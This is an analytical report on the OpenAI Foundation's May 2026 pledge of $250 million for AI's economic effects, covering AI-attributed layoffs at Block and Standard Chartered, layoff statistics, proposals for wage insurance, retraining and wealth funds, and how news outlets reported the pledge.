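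OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, so the best guide to what an AI company tells investors about these risks is Anthropic's, which became public on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns that developing its models faster than its safety measures could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could put customers off whichever side wins in court. The political risks described in the prospectus also include possible nationalisation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm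 society, which is close to the problem the Foundation says it wants to address.

Companies list many risks partly as a legal precaution, since shareholders who have been warned have a harder time suing. Companies also differ in what they choose to disclose. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, CNBC reported that it would describe public antipathy to AI as a key risk. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* repeated that report and noted that SpaceX had said little about opposition to AI itself. OpenAI's draft may not contain the same warnings as Anthropic's, even though the two companies sell similar products to similar customers and face the same legislators.

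Investors also care about who controls the company. In most listed companies, shareholders elect the directors, so they can replace a board that gives up too much profit. People who buy OpenAI's shares will not have that power as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a product they are counting on. Axios expected some investors to pay less for Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation, and thought that status mattered more than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, although OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too. The research firm PitchBook (2026) included governance in its score of Anthropic ahead of the company's listing and called Anthropic structurally simpler than OpenAI.

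Control of OpenAI was also at issue in California, where the Eyes on OpenAI coalition had asked the state's attorney general on 6 May to reopen his agreement with the company before any IPO. He has less reason to reopen it if the Foundation is visibly giving money away. This is probably the most direct way the pledge could have helped the listing, though there is no evidence that anyone at the Foundation thought of it in those terms.

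### Block: 4,000 jobs and one letter

In their Reuters report on the pledge, Soni and Seetharaman wrote that AI tools had raised fears of widespread job losses. They named Block and Standard Chartered as companies that had explicitly attributed recent layoffs to AI efficiencies.

Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App. On 26 February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders in a letter that the company would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. The layoffs, most of them planned for the first quarter, would leave just under 6,000 employees, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*. Dorsey attributed the cuts mainly to AI, writing that "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company." He called 2025 a strong year, did not mention any underperformance, and predicted that other companies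 would reach the same conclusion.

Block had other reasons to shrink. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs in several rounds. On 7 February, less than three weeks before the letter, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of staff could lose their jobs in annual performance reviews, as part of a wider overhaul of the business. If those jobs were among the 4,000, Block had planned up to a quarter of the cuts before Dorsey attributed them to AI.

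On the other hand, Block had invested heavily in AI and had built its own tool, called Goose, so the connection Dorsey drew between AI and the layoffs had some basis. A company that only wanted to trim costs would also be unlikely to cut 40% of its staff after a good year. AI probably made Dorsey willing to cut many more jobs than he otherwise would have, but his letter doesn't show that AI tools could already do the work of 4,000 people.

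### Standard Chartered: a target for 2030

On 19 May, eight days before the pledge, Standard Chartered announced a plan to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. These roles are in departments such as compliance, risk management and human resources. The bank is based in London but does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. It said it wanted a "simpler, faster and more connected operating model", which it would pursue through workforce planning as well as technology (The Online Citizen, *Standard Chartered targets 15% support role cut by 2030*, 2026).

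Standard Chartered announced that it would cut 15% of its back-office roles, and news outlets differed on how many jobs that meant. Aaj News' *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026) gives Reuters's calculation of more than 7,000. Retail Banker International used the bank's back-office headcount at the end of 2025, which was 52,271, and 15% of that is about 7,840. Semafor's *Standard Chartered to slash workforce by 15% over AI* (2026) mistakenly applied the 15% to the bank's entire workforce of about 80,000, which would mean 12,000 job cuts.

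Bill Winters, the chief executive, was blunter than the official announcement. He said the bank was making "job role reductions in favour of the machines" and in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital". He also said that some of those affected would retrain for other roles, and denied that this was cost-cutting. The denial is hard to accept in full, because the bank raised its profit targets the same day. Fintech News Singapore reports that the bank now aims for a return on tangible equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, excluding assets such as goodwill) of about 18% from 2030, up from 11.9% in 2025.

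"Recent layoffs" therefore describes Block fairly well but Standard Chartered poorly. When Reuters published its report, the bank had a target and more than four years to reach it, in part by moving people and perhaps by not replacing those who leave. The claim about AI is also a forecast of what the technology will be able to do by 2030. Many of the jobs are in hubs such as Bengaluru, Shenzhen and Warsaw, so most counts of American layoffs would not include them.

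### Why an employer might credit AI

Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading the morning after the letter, Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the AP. Attributing job cuts to AI makes an executive look ahead of the competition, while attributing them to overhiring or disappointing sales means admitting a mistake or a weakness. A listed company whose share price has lagged therefore has an obvious interest in citing AI.

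Employers can also mean several things when they cite AI as a reason for layoffs. AI may already do the work, managers may expect it to do the work later and cut jobs in advance, or the company may need the money to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, described the third case in April, saying that the money for those jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing them. Workers laid off for that reason have in a sense lost their jobs because of AI, even though it has not taken over their work.

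When voters are angry about AI, a company that sells to the public may instead prefer to blame layoffs on the economy. Many more employers can reduce their staff without announcing anything, by leaving vacancies open. The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI can therefore exceed the number of jobs AI has taken over and still be too low to reflect its full effect on employment.

### What the layoff counts measure

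The longest-running count comes from Goldman Sachs, one of the banks working on OpenAI's listing. Its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) in Fortune. That averages about 5,000 a month, so the layoffs announced in a single letter like Dorsey's can make up most of a typical month's total.

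Goldman counts a job only if the company announced a layoff and named AI as the reason. A hiring freeze or a team that shrinks as people leave doesn't count. Goldman also models AI's overall effect, and in June it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, roughly double the average of the announced layoffs. The two figures cover different things, but one would expect the gap if much of the effect comes through jobs that employers never fill.

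The US Labor Department counted 7.4 million workers who lost their jobs from 2023 to 2025 for reasons such as closures and lack of work. Goldman's 208,000 is less than 3% of that, even though its count ends ten months later. AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off marketing assistant is unlikely to get one.

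Challenger's monthly figures move around much more than the technology does:

| Period in 2026 | Announced job cuts for which employers cited AI |
|---|---|
| May | 38,579 (a record, about 40% of all cuts that month) |
| January to September | 120,136 (about 21% of all cuts) |
| October | 1,265 (the lowest month of the year) |

Almost a third of the nine-month total came in May. Challenger publishes each month's figures after the month ends, so people who read about the pledge on 27 May could not have known about the record, but they had already seen the announcements counted in it.

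By October the monthly figure had dropped 97% from its May record, and market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason employers gave most often in 2026. AI models improved a great deal over those five months, so the drop can't mean they had become less able to replace people. Announced cuts of every kind were low in October, which explains part of the drop. A few very large employers can also dominate one month's total and be absent from the next, and some employers may have decided it was no longer wise to mention AI. The May record is therefore poor evidence that AI was suddenly displacing far more people that spring.

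### What happened to the workers

Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by looking at who has a job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with workers of about the same age in less exposed ones. In August 2026 they found that employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other group, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

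The 19% is the employment gap between young people in more exposed and less exposed occupations, not a fall in the number of jobs. For example, if employment in both groups started at 100 and grew to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would put the more exposed occupations at about 89. The Stanford team found no comparable gap among experienced workers and concluded that the adjustment came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people.

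Comparing people of the same age is a good way to rule out a job market that is bad for everyone in their early twenties, but it is less useful for ruling out trouble in particular occupations. If technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then stopped hiring, young programmers would fall behind young nurses even without AI. The finding that experienced workers in the same occupations were doing fine makes that explanation less likely, though a company that has hired too many people often stops recruiting graduates first.

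Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei used the Labor Department's survey of displaced workers to compare people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers. Those from AI-exposed jobs took about a month longer to find a new job and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over, and about three weeks for younger ones.

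Mei sorted people by the kind of job they lost, so his comparison includes people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. The survey also covered job losses only up to the end of 2025, so he could have followed few people for a full year. Goldman cautioned that it was too early to judge some of the effects. But the size of the delay matches what the bank found in earlier waves of technological change, using individual records going back to 1979. In those waves, people who lost jobs to technology had slower real earnings growth for years afterward and a higher risk of losing another job.

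The two studies suggest that different groups need help. Young people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation aren't counted in layoff figures, while older workers who lose such a job seem to have the most trouble finding another.

Goldman has also found that industries that use more AI have had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. The bank calls the relationship statistically significant, but it is a correlation, and industries differ in many other ways. In August Goldman still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October it warned in a memo that they had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

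Wilkins doubts that automation explains the layoffs, because he sees little evidence that AI makes workplaces more productive. He cites a report by ActivTrak, a seller of employee-monitoring software, which found that employees who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. This is weak evidence, because people with heavy workloads may be more likely to use AI, and hours don't measure output. Layoffs could also cause the remaining staff to work longer days.

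Briggs's work on earlier automation gives a stronger reason for caution about the small totals. He found that companies have tended to save such layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If they do the same with AI, a low count while the economy is growing is weak evidence of how many jobs are at risk. Many of the cuts would then come at once in a recession, when employers could also blame the economy.

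## What the Foundation promised on 27 May 2026

Nobody knew in May how many jobs AI would eventually take, and the Foundation built its plan around that uncertainty. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Divya Siddarth and Wojciech Zaremba, argues that people can prepare without knowing exactly what will happen, by designing and testing new institutions before anyone urgently needs them. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, already ran the Foundation's work on AI resilience. Siddarth had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public a say in how AI develops.

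The Foundation said the initial $250 million would go to three areas: measuring AI's effects on the economy, supporting workers through near-term disruption, and finding ways to share the gains if wages no longer do so. Only the support for workers is direct help in the ordinary sense, and much of that would reach people through pilot schemes or government agencies.

### Measuring what AI does to the economy

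Siddarth and Zaremba want to know who ends up with the value AI creates. It could go to workers as wages, to companies as profit margins, to consumers as lower prices, to governments as tax revenue, or to the owners of capital. Existing statistics show some of these much better than others.

Their example is AI that benefits people as a digital good without changing their wages. Suppose a tenant uses a free chatbot to write a letter for which a lawyer would have charged $300. The tenant is $300 better off, but income statistics don't include this gain. The lawyer has lost $300 of income, and gross domestic product (GDP) falls too unless the tenant spends the money on something else, because GDP mostly counts things at the price people pay for them. Siddarth and Zaremba therefore want to measure what people can do and get access to, as well as what they earn.

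GDP can also make things look better than they are. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes four scenarios for the US economy, intended as illustrations, not forecasts. In the most extreme, GDP after thirty years is about 35% higher than it would have been without AI, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Labour's share of income, the part workers receive as pay, falls sharply. People who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI, and people who lose them are presumably worse off.

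Much of the research on AI and jobs counts how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. Siddarth and Zaremba call this useful but incomplete, because a job combines many tasks and employers can reorganise them. If AI takes over 40% of the hours worked by a firm's ten paralegals, six people can do the same amount of work. If the firm then cuts its prices and attracts 50% more work, it needs nine, and if it attracts 80% more, nearly eleven, though the task count is 40% in every case. The firm might also keep its experienced paralegals and stop hiring beginners, which is roughly the pattern the Stanford researchers found in payroll records.

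The announcement proposes new data systems modelled partly on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys households and employers to track jobs and pay. The other model is O*NET, a Labor Department database of the tasks and skills involved in nearly a thousand occupations. The new systems would record employment, wages, job changes and firms' behaviour, and keep a more current description of what each job involves. Where appropriate, they would link this information to workers' location, demographics and career stage. Unlike counts of announced layoffs, the data could show researchers where young people go when entry-level programming jobs disappear, or whether a laid-off marketing assistant ended up in a worse-paid job.

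Siddarth and Zaremba want such systems worldwide, and plan to fund studies of how AI could help people in low- and middle-income countries. This may be where a charity's money has the most effect, since good statistics can influence governments that spend thousands of times as much. The announcement invites the public to describe what they are seeing in their jobs and communities, but it doesn't offer any of OpenAI's own data on how people use its products at work. Their accounts may include things that surveys miss, although people who respond to an appeal from the OpenAI Foundation are unlikely to be typical workers.

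### Unemployment insurance

For people who lose their jobs, Siddarth and Zaremba list support while they look for work, easier access to unemployment insurance, expanded wage-loss insurance, help applying their experience to new roles, and routes into growing sectors.

Only 28% of unemployed people in the United States received unemployment insurance in 2025, with state rates ranging from 8% in Florida to 52% in Minnesota, according to Chiarenza's *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?* Those who qualify get about 40% of their previous weekly pay, for up to 26 weeks in most states. Some of the obstacles to getting benefits are practical. Federal Reserve researchers found that 20 states offer the application only in English. In 26 states, callers needed more than half an hour to reach a person or could not reach one.

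A charity could pay for translations, better software or advisers who help people apply, but only Congress and the states can raise benefits or change who qualifies. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, recommends both. Independent contractors, gig workers and people without enough recent work generally don't qualify now, so easier applications would do little for a graduate who can't find a first job.

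### Wage-loss insurance

Unemployment insurance normally stops when someone takes a new job, even if it pays much less. Wage-loss insurance starts at that point and covers part of the difference for a limited time. The United States ran a scheme of this kind for people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Under the rules described by Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a worker aged 50 or over could receive up to half of the gap between the old wage and the new one for two years:

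yearly payment = 0.5 × (old pay − new pay)

The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year, for an income of $45,000 before tax, and then dropped to $40,000 when the payments ended. The limits matter more for people who start with higher pay:

| Old pay | New pay | Half the yearly gap | Total received |
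|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 over two years |
| $70,000 | $45,000 | $12,500 | $10,000, used up in about ten months |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | Nothing, as the new pay is above $50,000 |

The programmer or financial analyst in the last row loses the most and gets nothing. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are well-paid office jobs, so a version for AI would need higher limits.

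The evidence for the scheme is fairly good. Hyman and colleagues followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after. Because disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, they made the same comparison among workers the government had turned down for trade assistance, and subtracted that difference. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four years. Earnings over the four years rose by more than $18,000, or about a quarter, not counting the insurance payments.

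Most of the gain came from people finding work sooner. They were no more likely to move into growing industries, contrary to what some supporters of wage insurance had hoped. The scheme was also very small, and if it covered far more people, they would compete with one another for the same jobs.

Hyman and colleagues calculate that the scheme more than paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. If the Foundation made the payments, the government would still collect those savings, so the Foundation's money would make more sense spent on a trial meant to persuade Congress. The average recipient claimed about $5,600, so the entire $250 million would cover some 45,000 people, more than enough to test whether the scheme works for younger or better-paid workers.

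Siddarth and Zaremba refer to "expanded" wage-loss insurance, but the American scheme has been closed to newly laid-off workers since 1 July 2022, when its legal authority lapsed and the U.S. Department of Labor could no longer certify them. Congress would have to revive the scheme before anyone could expand it.

A revived scheme would also need a rule for who counts as displaced by AI. For layoffs attributed to trade, government investigators with subpoena powers examined each group and approved about 61% of applications, but even they had trouble separating the effects of imports from those of automation. Employers' stated reasons would be a poor substitute for such investigations, as the layoff announcements of 2026 show. Dynan and colleagues suggest relying on signs such as mass layoffs or falling employment in an occupation, or covering everyone who is laid off, which would cost more.

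### The mixed record of retraining

Siddarth and Zaremba write that retraining "may be part of the answer" but that the evidence for traditional programmes is mixed. The main American experiment largely supports this. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs*, reported on a trial at more than 200 public job centres. Between November 2011 and April 2013, researchers randomly assigned over 34,000 job seekers to three groups. The first could use only basic services such as job listings, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get both and apply for training money.

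According to Mathematica, the research firm that led the trial, one-to-one help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over 30 months, or 7% to 20% depending on the data source. Adding access to training money produced no measurable further benefit over the same period.

The result is only weak evidence against training. The centres offered training money to a minority of their customers, and many people in the other groups found other ways to pay for courses. By the start of the second year, the groups were equally likely to be in training, so the trial was partly comparing trainees with trainees. Mathematica called the evidence inconclusive, though it thought the effect was unlikely to grow with time.

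Better results come from programmes that screen applicants, teach skills that local employers are short of and support people while they learn. Dynan and colleagues cite a review of such programmes that found substantial and lasting gains in earnings. More recent evidence suggests that retraining can help people in jobs exposed to AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took government-funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. For people from highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed work. The study was not a randomised trial, and people who choose to retrain may be more determined than those who don't. The exposed occupations may also have changed again since 2024,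 given how quickly AI has improved.

Help with looking for work is therefore probably the item on the Foundation's list that is best supported by evidence. It may be less effective in a slump, when helping one applicant can mean that another doesn't get the job.

### A say over AI, and agencies that can deliver

Siddarth and Zaremba also want workers to have "agency over AI deployment" and citizens to have a real voice in the institutions that shape economic change, but they don't explain how to achieve either. A charity can pay for research or train workers' representatives, but it can't make an employer consult its staff before introducing an AI system.

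Unions have traditionally done this job, and the Foundation was talking to unions in March, but the announcement doesn't mention them. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) points out that union membership in the United States is at a historic low. He proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would help unemployed people and give them a reason to join. This would shift some power from employers to workers, a more contentious aim than anything in the Foundation's plan for the transition.

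The plan is more specific about government. Siddarth and Zaremba argue that even the best-designed programme fails if nobody can run it, and they promise to invest in helping public agencies deliver services. The state of unemployment insurance suggests they are right. They think AI could help agencies do this, and could also give cheap advice on careers, money, health and the law to people without access to professionals. Some of these projects could create new customers for OpenAI, and the announcement sets no rules about which AI provider grantees should use.

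### Taxing capital, rents and windfalls

Siddarth and Zaremba acknowledge that none of this would be enough if automation sped up and wages became a much smaller part of national income. They want to study new ways governments could raise money and share it out if that happened.

One option is to tax capital more and labour less. Dynan and colleagues assume that wealthy owners of capital would pay an average tax rate of about 15% on income from AI, compared with the 25.9% that the richest fifth of households pay on all their income. In their extreme scenario, growth lowers federal debt by 49% of GDP after thirty years. If the richest fifth received the same money as a mix of pay and profit and paid 25.9%, debt would fall by 94% of GDP. A government that relies heavily on taxing pay could therefore miss much of the benefit of an AI boom.

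Higher taxes on capital also discourage investment and give companies a reason to move their profits abroad. Taxing only economic rents, the returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, would discourage investment less. Suppose an investor needs a return of 8% to build a data centre and expects 9%. A 20% tax on the whole return leaves 7.2%, so the investor doesn't build it. The same tax on only the part above 8% leaves 8.8%, which is enough to go ahead. In practice, the tax authority has to work out the minimum return, and investors have an incentive to exaggerate it.

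Siddarth and Zaremba also mention windfall mechanisms, which would take a share of exceptionally high profits. OpenAI had its own version, a cap on investors' returns, which it removed in October 2025. Seven months later the Foundation offered to fund work on similar ideas. A cap that only one company accepts puts it at a disadvantage in raising capital, which a law that also covered its competitors could avoid, so the two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent.

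### Alaska, Norway and the trouble with AI profits

The announcement names two models for a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the state. One is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 after the discovery of a huge oilfield on state land. The fund receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals and invests them in shares, bonds and property. The state can spend the earnings but not the principal. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

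Norway puts much more into its fund and pays no dividends to individuals. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns stakes in the oilfields. The net revenue goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which is worth about $2 trillion and invests only outside Norway, so that oil money doesn't overheat the domestic economy. Under a fiscal rule, the government spends roughly the fund's expected return over time, about 3% a year after inflation, through the ordinary budget. Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes.

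Both governments owned their oil before any company pumped it, so they could set the terms for its extraction. AI companies belong to their shareholders, and a government that wants part of them has to buy shares or take them through a tax. Dynan and colleagues point out that buying the shares with borrowed money is a bet.

Oil is also easier to tax because it stays where it is and inspectors can count the barrels. AI companies can move their intellectual property to another country, and a tax on AI profits requires someone to decide which companies are AI companies, or how much of a bank's profit comes from its chatbots. There may be no profit to tax for years, since OpenAI lost more than $20 billion in 2025. Most of the wealth so far has come from rising share prices, and much of the rise happens before a company lists. A public fund would have to invest early to benefit from that, and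 would sometimes lose money very visibly.

Population matters too. Suppose the US government owned all of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation and could draw 5% a year, roughly the rate at which Alaska draws on its fund. Shared among 340 million Americans, that would be:

0.05 × $852 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $125 each

Alaska's fund is about a tenth of that size, but fewer than 750,000 people live there. A national AI dividend would need stakes in many more companies, or much higher valuations, to replace a meaningful part of anyone's wages. Siddarth and Zaremba hope to share the gains with people around the world, which would spread the money far more thinly and require the few countries with large AI companies to give some of it to other countries.

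On the other hand, a new majority in Congress can cut a tax rate fairly easily, but would find it harder to give away shares that the public already owns. Alaska's experience shows the limits of this protection. Its fund has survived for half a century, but legislators now divide the yearly withdrawal between dividends and the state budget, and the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

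### Payments that start automatically

Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that taxes and dividends could adjust automatically when an indicator changes, such as labour's share of income, the number of displaced workers or the concentration of gains. Governments could then agree on the rules in advance instead of negotiating them in a crisis.

Senate Democrats proposed something similar in October. Their bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Another bill would tax AI tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use of their models. The tax would fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

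A formula with a single trigger is likely to fail in some plausible future, so a good one would need several. Even the most extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider adds only 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which would probably not trigger the longer benefits. The share of adults in the labour force also falls by 4 percentage points, but people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. A trigger based on labour's share of income would work in that scenario but not in a milder one, where the richest fifth receives all the extra income, partly as profit and partly as high salaries, so that labour's share hardly changes.

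National indicators can also miss the collapse of one occupation. The Progressive Policy Institute plans to design "livelihood insurance" that starts when an occupation changes broadly. OpenAI, the company, lists the project among its new policy ideas. This trigger better fits how AI seems to be affecting work so far, with large effects on some jobs and little on most.

### What the announcement leaves out

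Siddarth and Zaremba don't explain how the Foundation will divide the $250 million between research and direct help. If the three areas got equal shares, about $83 million would go towards the transition, including evaluations and work with governments. They write that the commitment covers "direct work" as well as grants and partnerships, so part of it may pay for the Foundation's own staff and projects.

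The Foundation shows some signs of a strong interest in research. Its announcement singles out simulations in which many AI agents interact, to model how economies might change as AI improves. A later job advertisement for the Foundation's *Head of Econ Lab*, with a salary of $300,000 to $600,000, describes a small team that will choose research to fund. The person hired would work out what the economics of transformative AI "actually means". That is reasonable to study, but it is very different from giving laid-off workers money for rent.

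In the announcement, Siddarth and Zaremba give no deadline for spending the money and don't say whether it counts towards the $1 billion the Foundation had promised in March. The word "initial" implies that more will follow, but they set no amount or condition for it. They name no recipients, which is understandable before an open call for proposals, but they also don't say which organisations can apply, in which countries, or whether individual workers can receive anything. Eligibility for the People-First AI Fund had been much clearer, with a published range for applicants' budgets.

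There are also no rules to protect grantees' independence. Siddarth and Zaremba promise "independent" measurement and rigorous evaluation, but they don't guarantee that researchers can publish results that are bad for OpenAI, or that people outside the Foundation will help choose who gets the money. This matters because a finding that AI is destroying jobs could affect both OpenAI's sales and the value of the Foundation's stake.

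The Foundation could provide all of these details later, when it opened its first call for proposals or signed its first grants. Siddarth and Zaremba gave no timing except that they expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year".

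## How the pledge was reported (late May and June 2026)

News reports mostly described the pledge as money for workers who might lose their jobs to AI. They seldom mentioned that OpenAI was preparing to go public, although that had been in the news for a week.

### The Reuters report

Much of the coverage drew on a Reuters report by Soni and Seetharaman, published on the day of the announcement. In about 300 words, they summarised the three areas of spending and mentioned the layoffs at Block and Standard Chartered. They gave the Foundation's stake as 26%, worth $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and noted that it had promised in March to spend at least $1 billion. They quoted nobody outside the Foundation. They also didn't mention OpenAI's planned listing, though two Reuters colleagues had reported on 20 May that the company would file within weeks.

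Ground News, a site that groups articles about the same event, counted 18 articles on the pledge on its page *OpenAI Foundation Commits $250 Million to Help Workers, Economies Navigate AI Disruption* (2026). Three other outlets had reposted the Reuters text. Ground News credited the International Business Times with breaking the story in the United States.

Reuters added the comparison with layoffs. Siddarth and Zaremba named no employers in the announcement and did not mention any recent job cuts. The comparison was reasonable because it helped explain why a charity might think workers needed help, but it also made the pledge look like a response to particular layoffs.

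The $130 billion figure for the stake was seven months old. Soni and Seetharaman made its date clear but gave no newer figure, although Vox's *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* had used $180 billion before the pledge. The pledge is a very small share of either figure, 0.19% of $130 billion and 0.14% of $180 billion, but the older one makes it look almost 40% more generous relative to the Foundation's wealth.

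On the Foundation's page, Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that the cost of getting the transition wrong is "immense", but Reuters quoted the word as "profound". Two American radio stations, WKZO and WHBL, ran the Reuters text with "profound", so the word was probably in the version Reuters sent out. Reuters may have worked from an advance text that the Foundation later edited, or somebody may have miscopied the sentence. An advance text or a briefing seems a little more likely, because Soni and Seetharaman also reported that grants would go to nonprofits and "a wide range of other organizations", a detail that is not in the announcement.

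The two words mean nearly the same thing here, so the difference is mainly useful for telling which later articles relied on Reuters and which writers had read the announcement.

### How other outlets changed the story

Siddarth and Zaremba promised to support workers and communities through "near-term disruption". Reuters described these people as facing "near-term displacement". Quartz's *OpenAI Foundation is committing $250 million to help workers navigate AI disruption* (2026) then described them as "confronting imminent job losses". Disruption could mean new duties or lower pay as well as unemployment, and the Foundation had not predicted that any particular group was about to lose its jobs. Quartz attributed its account to the announcement, but its list of priorities follows Reuters's so closely that Quartz may have paraphrased the Reuters report instead.

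*OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*, from the payments and commerce site PYMNTS, stayed closer to the announcement, quoting it at length and including the word "immense", but left out the Foundation's stake. Unlike Reuters, it also reported remarks Altman had made on 26 May, the day before the pledge, at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by then, that he was "delighted to be wrong" and that his intuitions had been "just off".

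Altman reassured people about jobs a day before the Foundation, which he helps to govern, warned that there was little time to prepare. He was also talking about roughly the group that had fallen behind in the Stanford payroll study. The two statements are awkward together, but they don't contradict each other, because Altman was talking about what had happened so far and the Foundation about what might come.

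Decrypt, a site known mainly for cryptocurrency news, read the pledge as an admission from within the industry. That reading is partly right, since Siddarth and Zaremba wrote without qualification that AI "is going to lead to huge economic changes", but they treated a large shift of income away from wages as one possible scenario.

Zaremba was blunter in an interview a few days later. He told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that even if OpenAI made the safest models, "that doesn't solve the problem of jobs" going away (Heath supplied the last two words). He compared AI to fire and electricity, which nobody can align, and said people needed to be "resilient to the outcomes". Heath took this to imply that Zaremba and OpenAI were comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. The interview is better evidence than the pledge of whether people at OpenAI expect workers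 to lose jobs to AI. It also suggests that OpenAI's leaders emphasised different things that week, because Altman had just described his own earlier expectations as too gloomy.

### Altman's post, and whose pledge it was

Altman also publicised the pledge on X. According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that AI should "dramatically increase quality of life and individual freedoms" and described the $250 million as a commitment to "measurement, transition support, and new approaches to broadly shared prosperity". The quoted passage does not mention workers or job losses. His description is closer to the announcement than most of the headlines were, since it lists all three areas in order and does not suggest that most of the money is for any one of them.

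The American Bazaar reported that Altman, as OpenAI's chief executive, had "announced a major new initiative", with the money going through the Foundation. PYMNTS attributed the pledge to OpenAI in its headline. The AI newsletter The Deep View attributed sentences from the Foundation's announcement to OpenAI in its item *OpenAI prepares for AI's economic shock*. Reuters correctly introduced the Foundation as the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but a few paragraphs later reported that OpenAI had committed $1 billion in March "through the non-profit".

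This reverses the legal relationship, in which the Foundation controls the company. The company gets goodwill from headlines like these even though it has not promised any of its own money.

Journalists had some reason, however, to treat the Foundation and the company as one organisation. The two boards had almost the same members, Zaremba came from the company, and the company's chief executive publicised the Foundation's pledge to his own followers. Readers could understandably see them as one too. Those who do are more likely to regard the pledge as public relations, so the confusion can hurt OpenAI as well as help it.

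### Headlines about workers and a "first" commitment

Headlines in Quartz and PYMNTS presented the whole $250 million as help for workers. But support for workers is one of three areas in the announcement, and Siddarth and Zaremba didn't say how the money would be divided. The headlines are accurate only if better labour statistics and research on taxing capital count as help for workers. Both might help workers eventually, but someone who had just lost a job would probably expect something else from a fund for "AI-disrupted workers".

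Heath made the opposite mistake when he described the pledge as "$250 million for researching 'economic futures'". Research is a large part of the plan, perhaps the largest, but Siddarth and Zaremba also promised pilots "at a meaningful scale" and direct support for people going through the transition. Until the Foundation publishes its grants, outsiders can't know which description is more accurate.

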